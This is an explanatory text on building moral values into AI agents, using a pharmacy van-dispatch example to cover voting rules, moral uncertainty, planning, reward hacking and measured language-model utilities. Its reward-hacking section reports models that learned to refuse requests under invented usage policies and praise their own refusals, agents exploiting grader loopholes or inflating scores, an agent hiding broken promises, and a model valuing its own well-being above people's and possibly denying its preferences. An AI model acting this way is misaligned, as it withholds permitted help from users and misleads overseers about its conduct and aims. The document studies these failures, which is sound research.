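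To test the rules on the Moral Machine data, the researchers treated each of 137 countries as one voter with 24 fitted weights. They generated 100 random policies for each election and scored each policy with each country's weights. They also simulated the approvals, in some elections by assuming that a country approves of the 20, 30 or 40 per cent of policies that it values most. The results for 60 elections were as follows:

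| Rule | Elections in which a policy with under half of the votes passed | Typical approval of the least popular policy that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 0 | 52% |
| Proportional veto | 60 | 28% |
| Approval-weighted veto | 0 | 61% |
| Approval-weighted veto, then removal of decisively worse policies | 0 | 100% |

Every election had at least one policy that all 137 countries approved of. The first three rules still accepted other policies, while the last accepted only those with unanimous approval.

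The broad agreement among countries leaves out most disagreement between people, because each country's weights pool many people's choices before the vote. The veto protects a minority of countries, not a minority of people, and a country of one million people counts as much as one of a billion. When the researchers used the weights of 301 individuals from a kidney survey, majority approval accepted a patient in 37 of 60 elections whom a minority was entitled to block. This never happened in the Moral Machine elections. Pooling probably explains part of the difference, though the two tests also differ in other ways. The researchers never asked anyone whether they approved of the policies, so the test shows how the rules behave, not which policies people around the world would consent to.

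### Weighing moral theories

A single designer can face a similar problem if she is unsure which moral theory is right. A common proposal is to multiply each theory's score for an option by her *credence* in the theory, meaning how probable she thinks it is, and add the results. Baum and Slavkovik combine this with uncertainty about the facts:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c)

Here *c* runs over the ways the world might be, *v* runs over the theories' value functions, and Pr(c, v) is the probability of each combination.

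Suppose the designer has 60 per cent credence in the original sum and 40 per cent in a theory that gives each promise a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1. On the promise theory, A is still worth 1.2 but B is worth 5 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 2.0. The combined score is 1.2 for A and 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 1.4 for B. The van does the routine round, although the designer thinks the theory favouring A is more likely to be true. The method is meant to give a theory more influence when more is at stake under that theory.

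But the stakes depend on the unit, as they did with the third pharmacist. If we divide all the promise theory's values by four, it still ranks B above A, but the combined scores are 0.84 for A and 0.80 for B. The problem is harder with theories than with people, because theories can differ about what has value at all, and there is nobody to interview about how strongly a theory favours B. A theory that absolutely forbids breaking promises may need an infinite penalty for breaking one, which would decide the case even if the designer's credence in the theory were one in a million.

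In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose scaling each theory so that its scores across the options have the same variance. If A and B are the only options, the gap between them is then the same size under both theories, and A wins by 60 to 40. This gives a definite answer but removes the difference in stakes, which was the reason for using numbers. Eckersley argues that other methods, including an imaginary parliament in which theories vote, also have some version of the exchange-rate problem.

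### Whether an agent should have a single value function

Eckersley's main argument is that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a value function in the strict mathematical sense. It relies on impossibility theorems in *population ethics*, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of these, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that four plausible conditions conflict. In a simplified version, we start with a thousand people who all have an excellent life, at a welfare level of 90, and make four comparisons:

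1. Raise everyone to 91 and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living, at level 1. This is no worse, because everyone gains and the new lives are worth living.
2. Put everyone in this larger population at level 2. This is at least as good if the added group was big enough, because it removes a great inequality.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better, because everybody gains equally.
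4. Compare the result with the original thousand people. The original population is at least as good, because no number of barely worthwhile lives is better than a population with excellent ones.

The first three comparisons imply that the final population is better than the original, which contradicts the fourth. A value function gives each population one number, so it cannot satisfy all four comparisons. The conditions that Baum and Slavkovik call minimal for combining values require that adding a positive value always improves the total evaluation. If the values are people's welfare, this rules out judging by average welfare, which falls when a new person is happy but less happy than everyone else.

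Eckersley proposes making the agent uncertain about its objective. The agent could treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. At least two of the four comparisons must then be uncertain, because any three would determine the fourth. Alternatively, the agent could give each possible ranking a probability. Every ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more.

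One reply he considers is that present systems are too limited for these theorems to matter. He answers that medical and bureaucratic systems already trade off people's length and quality of life, and that small decisions can add up. This does not fully answer the objection, because the theorems compare populations of different sizes and the van serves the same six patients whichever way it goes. However, he also points to other impossibility results, such as those about fairness in risk scores, that apply when the population is fixed.

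Eckersley argues that the conflict remains if the agent has a complete ranking of outcomes, even if it learned that ranking from people. Using credences to combine theories into one score does not avoid the conflict either, because the score still ranks every outcome.

Many philosophers would give up one of the conditions. Michael Huemer, for example, accepts that a sufficiently large population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The evidence that people barely distinguish 2,000 birds from 200,000 gives some reason to distrust intuitions about enormous populations. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into a machine while people disagree so widely. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it concerns our present ignorance and does not rule out a single correct value function.

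An uncertain agent still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could take the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a sufficient margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. He admits that any such rule will sometimes violate the conditions, if only by failing to act. If nobody at the pharmacy answers the phone, the van stays in the yard, which all three pharmacists consider the worst option.

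## Letting an agent act on the values

So far, the pharmacy's agent has chosen a single trip. An agent that works unattended makes many choices, and each one affects what it can do next. Suppose the first patient's added risk is 15 percentage points, so that option A, the trip to her house, is worth 0.9 and option B, the routine round, is worth 1.0. The van may have time for both. Her house is close, so if the van goes there first, it has a 90 per cent chance of also finishing the round. If it starts with the round, which is long, the chance of reaching her in time is only 30 per cent. Starting with A is therefore worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.8, and starting with B is worth 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.27. An agent that considers only the next trip starts with B, which is worth about 0.5 less.

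### Planning several steps ahead

The standard way to plan is to work backwards from the end:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

Here *s* is the present situation, *s′* is a situation that action *a* may lead to, *P* is the probability of reaching *s′*, and *R* is the value gained or lost in that step. The value of a situation is the value the best available action brings now plus the value the agent can expect afterwards.

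Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, note that most machine ethics systems take the best immediate action. They adapt the backward method to moral theories, including those that do not use numbers. In their example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and a new supply arrives in two hours. For each hour he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying. His neighbour Carla has insulin but has not given him permission to take it. If he takes it, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies and a 10 per cent chance that both die.

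For each theory, the planner needs a rule that assigns a *moral worth* to a single step, a rule that combines this worth with probabilities and the worth of later steps, and a way to rank the results. For a utilitarian theory, worth is a number, say −10 per death, and the planner takes the probability-weighted sum. In the last hour, waiting is worth −6 and taking the insulin is worth −5. In the first hour, taking it is still worth −5, but waiting is worth 0.6 × −10 + 0.4 × −5 = −8, since Hal should take the insulin if he survives the hour. He should therefore take it at once. For an absolute theory against stealing, worth is either "law broken" or "law not broken", and a plan fails if it has any chance of breaking the law. Under this theory, Hal should wait.

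If the people responsible for the system rank one theory above the other, the planner follows that ranking. If they rank the theories equally, it uses *hypothetical retrospection*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of imagining looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome is open to complaint under a theory if another plan could have turned out better by that theory and had better prospects when the decision was made, so bad luck alone is not a ground for complaint. The planner weights each complaint by the probability of the outcome, adds up the results and picks the plan with the lowest total.

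Suppose the van's agent ranks the original sum equally with a rule against breaking promises, and the added risk is back at 20 points. After the routine round, there is a 20 per cent chance that the patient ends up in hospital, in which case the sum supports a complaint because A had the better prospects. After a visit to her, the rule supports a complaint whatever happens, because the van has broken five promises. The routine round therefore wins, and it would win at any added risk short of certainty, even if an admission weighed 600 instead of 6.0. Unlike the use of credences, this method needs no exchange rate between theories, but it avoids one by ignoring how large a loss is.

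With only one numerical theory, the method always agrees with expected value, because the plan with the highest expected value never attracts a complaint and every worse plan has some outcome that does. Kolker and colleagues object to expected utility because, if an injury counts −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death. The same objection applies to their own planner when utility is its only theory.

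They tested the planner on a longer version of Hal's problem, with twenty ten-minute steps, a chance that someone catches him and the option of leaving money for Carla. When Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the planner chose stealing, with a complaint total of 0.109. Adding the absolute ban on stealing raised the total to 0.237 but did not change the choice, probably because Hal usually dies before he reaches the insulin and so seldom breaks the ban. When Carla's welfare came first, Hal had to stay at home, because any risk to her outweighed any benefit to him.

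Repeating a good action can also cause problems. A program that manages a company's investments might keep donating to charity until the company is bankrupt, because each donation counts as good. Kolker and colleagues therefore give the agent a budget and discard any plan whose expected cost exceeds it.

### Limits on computation

The planner solved each version of Hal's problem in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. But the number of possible courses of events can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and Kolker and colleagues recommend their algorithm only for small problems.

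Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, argues that this difficulty affects almost every ethical theory one might program. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the work it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Stenseke illustrates the idea with a salad bar with 30 ingredients. If the ingredients' tastes added up, one could consider each ingredient once and keep the good ones. If the taste depends on the combination, finding the best salad may require checking all 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which takes about 34 years at one per second. A computer that checks a billion per second needs about a second for 30 ingredients, 13 days for 50, and about 37 years for 60.

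The van's sum is easy because a kept promise is worth 0.1 whatever else happens. If the value of each delivery depended on which others the van made, for example because some customers collect medicines for their neighbours, the agent would face the salad problem.

Stenseke finds similar difficulties in predicting consequences, applying general rules and learning from examples, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This conclusion is limited, because the results concern guaranteeing the best answer in the worst case. A dispatcher can use a good route without proving that it is the best one. But an agent that is said to maximise value will usually be approximating, so its designer needs to know what the approximation leaves out.

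In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) show how much an agent can lose by taking a shortcut. They distinguish *breadth*, the number of parties and relationships an agent keeps track of, from *depth*, the number of steps it looks ahead. With a fixed amount of computing, an agent can increase one only by reducing the other. In the simplest version of their model of computing requirements, doubling the breadth roughly halves the depth.

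Their example is a moderator on a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" through whom the extremists reach the moderates. The moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. A sanction lowers polarisation immediately but causes resentment, which spreads through the network and fades slowly. Higher scores are better:

| Steps the agent looks ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction extremists and connector |
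|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

An agent that looks two steps ahead sanctions all three, which is worse in the long run by about 0.32. An agent that groups the connector with the extremists has to treat them alike, so it makes the same mistake however far ahead it looks.

Kanwal and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how resentment spreads. A real moderator would have to guess, and errors could build up with every step, so looking further ahead might not help.

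### When optimisation finds the errors

More computing power can also make matters worse if the value function is wrong. Each promise kept earns the van's agent 0.1, which is a fair weight for the delivery promises the pharmacists had in mind. But an agent that is free to make promises can promise sixty customers a text at noon and then send the texts, earning 6.0, as much as for averting an admission. Nobody could have noticed this flaw from the choice between A and B, because the list of promises was fixed.

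Economists and computer scientists call this *Goodhart's law*: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. In AI research, an agent that raises its score while doing worse at what its designers wanted is *reward hacking*. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how it happens. A program can give three replies to a question:

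| Reply | How often the program gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature that reply 3 happens to have a lot of. Reply 3 therefore gets the highest reward, even though it is the worst reply. The reward still looks sound in ordinary use, because higher rewards go with higher quality there.

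How much harm this does depends on how many replies the program draws. One reply picked at random has an average quality of 0.74. If the program draws five replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, the average rises to 0.84, because the five seldom include reply 3. If it draws a hundred, they usually include reply 3, and the average falls to 0.47.

Researchers have measured the same rise and fall in real systems. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an experiment in which a program generated many answers and a learned checker picked the one it scored highest. The true score peaked at about 512 answers and dropped to 0.10 at 2,048, while the checker's score kept rising. When the program instead picked answers by running them to see whether they worked, the true score climbed steadily to 0.83.

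In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a learned judge supplies the reward during training. They treated one large language model as the gold standard, trained smaller models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, and then used these smaller judges to train other models. When a judge scored without reasoning first, the scores it gave the model in training kept rising, but the gold standard's scores for that model began to fall.

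Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got very high scores from the gold standard too, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising the refusal. One small model trained this way beat a much stronger one in about 90 per cent of comparisons on a public test of creative writing, where another language model was the judge. A pharmacy that checked its agent's decisions by asking a second AI system might therefore get false reassurance.

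The reward does not have to be learned. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a model with a reward that, like the van's sum, added up several features. The model earned points for searching, citing sources, formatting correctly and giving the right answer. Its reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The points for a right answer were the hardest to earn, and the model could earn the others without answering correctly.

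However, an error does no harm if the agent never comes across it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge that accepted any answer placed outside the box where the final answer belonged. One model began to exploit this at step 150 of its training, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model, which gave such answers only 5 times in 76,800 attempts, never did. A pharmacy could run its agent for months without trouble while the flaw about promises remained in the agent's weights.

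In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment very well and maximises a fixed score for outcomes. They prove that under certain conditions the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. An incompetent agent is safe under the same conditions. A robot with random controls falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results, much as drawing five replies was better than drawing one or a hundred.

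Their conditions include a huge range of possible outcomes, nearly all of them worth much less than the present state. A choice between two delivery trips does not meet these conditions, though the options of a superintelligent machine may. For the van, it is probably enough to restrict what the agent can do, for example by letting it choose trips but not make promises. But a constraint like this stops only the exploits that somebody has thought of, and the designer has to think of more each time the agent gets a new ability.

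### When to ask

An agent that is unsure of its weights can also ask a person. Suppose it believes that an admission weighs either 3 or 9, with equal probability. At an added risk of 20 points, A is worth either 0.6 or 1.8, which averages 1.2, and B is worth 1.0. If the agent has to act at once, it chooses A and expects 1.2. If it asks the pharmacist first, it will choose B when she answers 3, for 1.0, and A when she answers 9, for 1.8. That averages 1.4, a gain of 0.2, so the agent should ask if interrupting her would lose less value than that.

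An answer has value only if it could change the decision. An agent that thinks an admission weighs either 6 or 12 is just as unsure, but A is worth 1.2 or 2.4 and wins either way, so asking is pointless. The answer also has to be reliable. If the pharmacist is right 86 per cent of the time, about as consistent as people were on the controversial kidney choices, her answer is worth only about 0.12.

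*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into an assistant based on a language model. The assistant lists several things the user might want and gives each a weight. It then simulates the answers to a possible question, estimates how well it could act after each one, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a test of household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model that the researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6 per cent better than an assistant that always asked.

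When users could easily correct the assistant after it acted, the assistant often concluded that asking first brought no benefit. The pharmacy's agent might likewise show its plan on a screen and let the pharmacist change it before the van leaves. These results warrant a little caution because language models played the users, and real people may give vaguer answers or fail to notice a mistake.

Uncertainty also gives an agent less reason to exploit its own score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that if the agent's success depends on what the human really wants, and the agent does not fully know what that is, it no longer gains by deception. But this protects the pharmacy only for the values that the designer has made the agent uncertain about. For example, an agent that is unsure about admissions but certain that every promise is worth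 0.1 will telephone about the admissions and keep texting sixty customers at noon.

### Trust and social norms

Other pharmacies in town may have agents too. In *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, Kuipers (2016) starts from the textbook definition of a rational agent as one that maximises its own expected reward, and argues that a society of such agents can produce bad outcomes for all its members.

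Suppose two pharmacies sometimes have an emergency when their own van is away. The patient's added risk is 50 percentage points, so borrowing the other pharmacy's van is worth 0.5 × 6.0 = 3.0. The lender misses a routine round, worth 1.0. If each agent counts only its own customers, neither ever lends. If both lent whenever the other had an emergency, each would gain 2.0 for every pair of emergencies. Game theorists have studied many situations like this, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kuipers (2020), in *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, points out that people who play these games tend to do better than the theory of self-interested players predicts.

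Kuipers explains this by trust, which he defines as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects others to behave well. People also rely on *social norms*, regularities in behaviour that they can count on when planning. A painted line protects drivers from oncoming traffic only because nearly everyone stays on their own side. He thinks robots need such norms built in as fast rules for familiar situations, with slower reasoning to explain and revise them. Robots should also signal that they are trustworthy. A self-driving car in a narrow street, for example, should slow down visibly before any pedestrian appears. If an accident happens, people are then more likely to accept that it was unavoidable.

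One reply is that these agents have the wrong value function. An agent that counted everyone affected, as a transaction value does, would lend the van, because 3.0 is more than 1.0. Kuipers concedes that utility can in principle be defined as the welfare of everyone in society, but says that this is much harder and that people in AI and robotics seldom seriously propose it. In the later chapter he describes several attempts to design utility functions that produce better results for everybody.

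An agent that counts everyone equally still needs trust, however. If the other pharmacy always borrows and never lends, the agent will keep lending, because each loan still prevents more harm than it causes. Its own customers will bear all the losses, and its owners will probably switch it off. To avoid this, the agent has to judge which partners will reciprocate and show them that it will too.

A designer can also add trust to the sum as a feature. If each broken promise subtracts another 0.05 because the customer relies on the pharmacy less, A falls from 1.2 to 0.95 and the van does the routine round. Kuipers's own discussion of a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others gives this reply some support. He thinks even a purely utilitarian calculation would protect the patient, because if people knew that surgeons did this, they would avoid routine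 examinations and more of them would die of undetected cancer.

But the 0.05 applies only if the customer finds out. An agent that can blame the traffic loses no trust by breaking a promise, so A goes back to 1.2. The agent then has a reason to break promises when it can most easily hide doing so. Customers who learn that it calculates this way will trust it less, even if they never catch it breaking a promise. A designer can avoid this by using the value function to compare rules instead of single trips, and counting what happens when everyone knows the rule. If "keep delivery promises unless the added risk is above 30 points" has the highest value, the agent follows it this afternoon and does the routine round, although the sum for this trip alone favours the first patient.

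## Checking the values an AI system already applies

In the examples so far, the pharmacy has known its agent's weights because a designer wrote them down or fitted them to people's choices. If the pharmacy uses a language model to dispatch the van instead, the model will choose where to send it even though nobody has set a weight for admissions. Language models choose between outcomes quite consistently, and researchers can fit weights to those choices much as they would to a pharmacist's.

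### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences of 23 language models. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, because many models lean towards one letter. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so by default a program selected only about 9,000 of them, favouring pairs that looked close in value and outcomes that had seldom come up.

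Mazeika and colleagues then fitted the Gaussian version of the random utility model, which gave each outcome an average utility and its own amount of random variation. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent when they fitted utilities to random answers. The fit was better for more capable models, which also had fewer circular preferences. Their utilities for gambles came closer to the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes' utilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires them to equal.

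Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". As further evidence, they used a simple linear formula to estimate large models' utilities fairly well from the models' internal activity. A more cautious reading is that a single list of numbers summarises the models' choices well, whatever produces them. That reading is enough for the pharmacy, which mainly needs to know where the van will go.

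More capable models also had similar utilities, even when different companies had built them. The researchers suspect overlapping training data is the cause. If so, a pharmacy that compares one company's model with another's is not getting an independent check.

When two outcomes were close in value, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", regardless of which outcome had that label. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50-50 split, which the researchers interpret as indifference. They have some evidence for this, since utilities derived from the averaged data predicted held-out choices better. But an agent in use sees its options once, in one order. If it always picks the first of two close options, the van will go to whichever destination is listed first, and the agent will appear indifferent in an audit that reports only averages.

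### From utilities to exchange rates

To find an exchange rate, the researchers vary the quantity of each good, for example the number of people from a given country whom someone saves from a terminal illness. They then fit a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

*N* is the number of units, and *b* is the utility of one unit because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The slope *a* measures how strongly the choices respond to the number of units. Every tenfold increase adds the same amount of utility, so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. The researchers dropped goods that the curve fitted poorly.

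Suppose the curves for two countries have the same slope but different intercepts, *b₁* and *b₂*. Then *N₁* lives from the first country are worth as much as *N₂* lives from the second when

a ln(N₁) + b₁ = a ln(N₂) + b₂

which gives

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

If the intercepts differ by an amount equal to the slope, the exchange rate is 2.7 to 1. The rate is 7.4 to 1 if they differ by twice the slope, and 20 to 1 if they differ by three times the slope.

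The slope therefore matters as much as the preference between the countries. Suppose a model chooses one life from the second country over one from the first 93 per cent of the time. If the difference between the two random errors has a variance of 1, this implies a utility gap of 1.5. With a slope of 0.5, the gap is three times the slope and the exchange rate is 20 to 1. With a slope of 1.5, the gap equals the slope and the rate is 2.7 to 1. A model that barely distinguishes 10 lives from 100 will have a small slope and enormous exchange rates, even if its preference between the two countries is no stronger than another model's. The people who took little account of the number of drowning birds would presumably show similarly extreme rates between species.

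If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on how many lives are being compared. Suppose the first country's curve is ln(N) and the second's is 0.5 ln(N) + 3. One life from the second country is then worth about 20 from the first, but 100 lives from the second are worth only about 200, or two each.

The curve would also be an odd value function for an agent, because it would make the agent more cautious than most people who run ambulances would want. An even chance of saving either 1 life or 100 would have the same expected utility as saving 10 for certain, although the gamble saves 50.5 lives on average.

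### Lives by nationality

By this method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* summarises the full order, from most to least valued, as Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans, with one Nigerian life valued at about 20 American lives. GPT-4o would also trade about ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

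If the pharmacy's agent applied the 20 to 1 rate literally and gave a Nigerian patient's hospital admission the original weight of 6.0, it would give an American's only 0.3. Option B, the routine round, is worth 1.0, so the agent would choose it and leave the American waiting even if she were certain to end up in hospital. The pharmacist might not discover this preference by asking, since Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

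Newer models also make orderly choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven such models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were government policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or species. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and outcome type.

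The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* (2026) covers six models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. The Center, where most of the *Utility Engineering* researchers work, asked the models to choose between pairs of prominent people, companies or countries. For example, it asked which of two countries the model trusted more "to be a force for good in the world". The Center fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers and converted the scores to Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players.

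The dashboard does not update the figures on lives, because its questions contain no quantities. A lead of 400 Elo points means that the model is ten times as likely to pick the higher-rated country as the other, but this does not make one life from the first country worth ten from the second. For example, a person can trust Switzerland more than a neighbouring country and still think that a Swiss patient's kidney matters no more than anyone else's.

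The Center for AI Safety also drops refusals from the count. If a model declined 95 of every 100 comparisons, its ranking of countries would come from the other five, and the score alone would not show that it usually refuses. The downloadable files include the outcome of each pair, so readers can check how often a model refused.

### Whether the rates belong to the model or to the question

The original experiment did not let the models rate two options as equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested what difference this makes by having GPT-4o compare lives from the same 11 countries on two answer scales. On a four-point scale that forced a preference, some countries again scored higher than others. When the scale had a fifth point in the middle, labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

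Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of fitting curves, so they did not recalculate the exchange rates. Their results are still strong evidence against reading 20 to 1 as a settled view about what lives are worth. A defender of the original result can reply that an agent without preferences should split its forced choices evenly, whereas GPT-4o's leaned consistently one way. The model may also have learned in training that "No preference" is the acceptable answer to a question about nationality.

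The van's agent often has to choose whom to serve, because the van can make only one trip. As in the kidney exchange, weights that only break ties can still greatly affect who gets served. A preference that GPT-4o shows only when it cannot answer "No preference" could have a similar effect on deliveries. The pharmacy can avoid this by giving the agent another option, such as drawing lots or calling the pharmacist.

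Adding substantive options changes the answers too. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares dilemmas with two options and with four. When the model had to act, having four options moved both people and models away from options that expressed protection, truthfulness, care and justice, and towards ones that expressed wisdom, cooperation and adaptability. So a model that always sends the van to the first patient when it can only choose between two trips might send her medicine by taxi if it also had that option. That would probably be an improvement, but a weight fitted to the two-option answers would not predict it.

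A co-author of *Utility Engineering* has told critics that the exchange rates come much closer to 1 when the models reason before answering, and suggested treating the two results as snap and considered judgments. If that holds generally, the alarming rates apply mainly to systems that answer immediately. The wording of the question also affects the results. In the original prompt, the model is asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, but the prompt doesn't spell out what happens to the people in the option it rejects. When one critic reworded it, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker.

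Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks, translating the questions into six other languages, introducing typing errors, relabelling the options and inserting long software logs before the questions. The utilities hardly changed, but the model was doing the same task in every variation.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task during which models compared outcomes. They told five models to settle each comparison while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and added a fifth version with only the question. The models could write several hundred words of reasoning before they answered. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order stayed much the same from one task to another, but the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

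Both results can be true because the exchange rate is an exponential. If the slopes are equal, the gap between two intercepts needs to shift by only 0.9 times the slope to change the exchange rate 2.47-fold. A shift that small would rarely reorder very different outcomes, so a check that compares whole lists of utilities can easily miss it.

In a companion experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes" or a more interesting culture. Compared with its own average over the five versions, every model favoured richer countries (the Global North) more on the bare question and less in the video script. An audit that asks only bare questions would therefore have overstated how much these models favour richer countries, on average, in the other versions.

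A 2.47-fold shift is enough to change where the van goes. Dividing the weight of 6.0 by 2.47 gives 2.4, which makes option A, the trip to the first patient, worth 0.49 instead of 1.2. That is less than the routine round, which is still worth 1.0. If the weight could be 2.47 times too high or too low, the error could change the choice unless the first patient's added risk was above 41 percentage points or below 7. Trhlik and colleagues did not study hospital admissions and parcels, and a narrow job may well produce steadier rates. The pharmacy can find out by asking its questions inside the actual dispatching task.

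### Preferences and behaviour

Even after measuring the utilities as carefully as it can, the pharmacy still has to find out whether the agent acts on them. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, it was more than 60 per cent of the time. However, naming a painting is still close to answering a survey, so the result may not show how an agent would act.

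Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the quality of a model's work depends on how highly the model ranks the outcome the work would bring about. They gave seven models four tasks: writing essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translating from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models then compared the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

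If the utilities worked as incentives, the models should have done better work for preferred outcomes. The judges favoured that work 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and job showed a reliable improvement. A plain instruction to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were able to do better. Clearly harmful causes also affected the work. When winning would have funded one, the entry beat a version with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time.

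This is reassuring for anyone who fears that a model will quietly do worse work for people it ranks low. It is less reassuring about the van, where the agent has to choose between two trips. Making that choice is much closer to answering the survey that produced the utilities than to writing a better essay. The result for harmful causes also shows that a promised consequence can affect the work, at least when the model has probably been trained to avoid that consequence.

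In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct test for choices under uncertainty. They gave language models medical cases and asked them to decide that the patient has the disease, decide that the patient does not, or leave the decision to someone else. Separately, they asked how probable the disease was. From both answers, one can work out how much weight a model's decisions give to avoiding each bad outcome.

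Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing a disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. An agent that minimises the expected penalty will diagnose the disease when its probability is above 50 per cent, rule it out when the probability is below 5 per cent, and defer in between. A researcher who observes the probabilities at which a model switches between these choices can work out the ratios between its three penalties. Asking the model separately for the probability of disease helps to distinguish a model that penalises missed diseases heavily from one that gives the disease a high probability.

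Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state their own cost ratios. The costs fitted to the models' decisions matched 61 to 82 per cent of them, depending on the model, while the stated costs matched only 24 to 60 per cent. For Llama 4 Scout, the two figures were nearly equal, at 61.3 and 60.4 per cent. The fitted costs had some advantage because some models deferred almost every time in certain settings, which a cost function that always favours deferring would predict very well. But the gap for the other models is large enough that the pharmacist should not rely on asking the agent how many late parcels equal an admission. She will learn more by giving it cases with different risks and seeing where its decision changes.

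The researchers then tried to set how bad the models considered each outcome by stating it in the prompt. The implied ratios usually moved in the right direction, but some stopped short, some overshot and a minority moved the wrong way. Supplying a probability also had the side effect of making the models more decisive, as if deferring had become a worse option. A pharmacy that adds "the risk is 20 per cent" to the agent's instructions may therefore change both what the agent knows about the patient and how it weighs the options.

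### Retraining a model's values

If instructions work only partly, the developer can try to change the values by further training. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match a simulated citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who deliberate on a public question. In the simulation, a larger language model played six citizens on each question, with ages, jobs, incomes and other details taken from American census data and party affiliations drawn at random.

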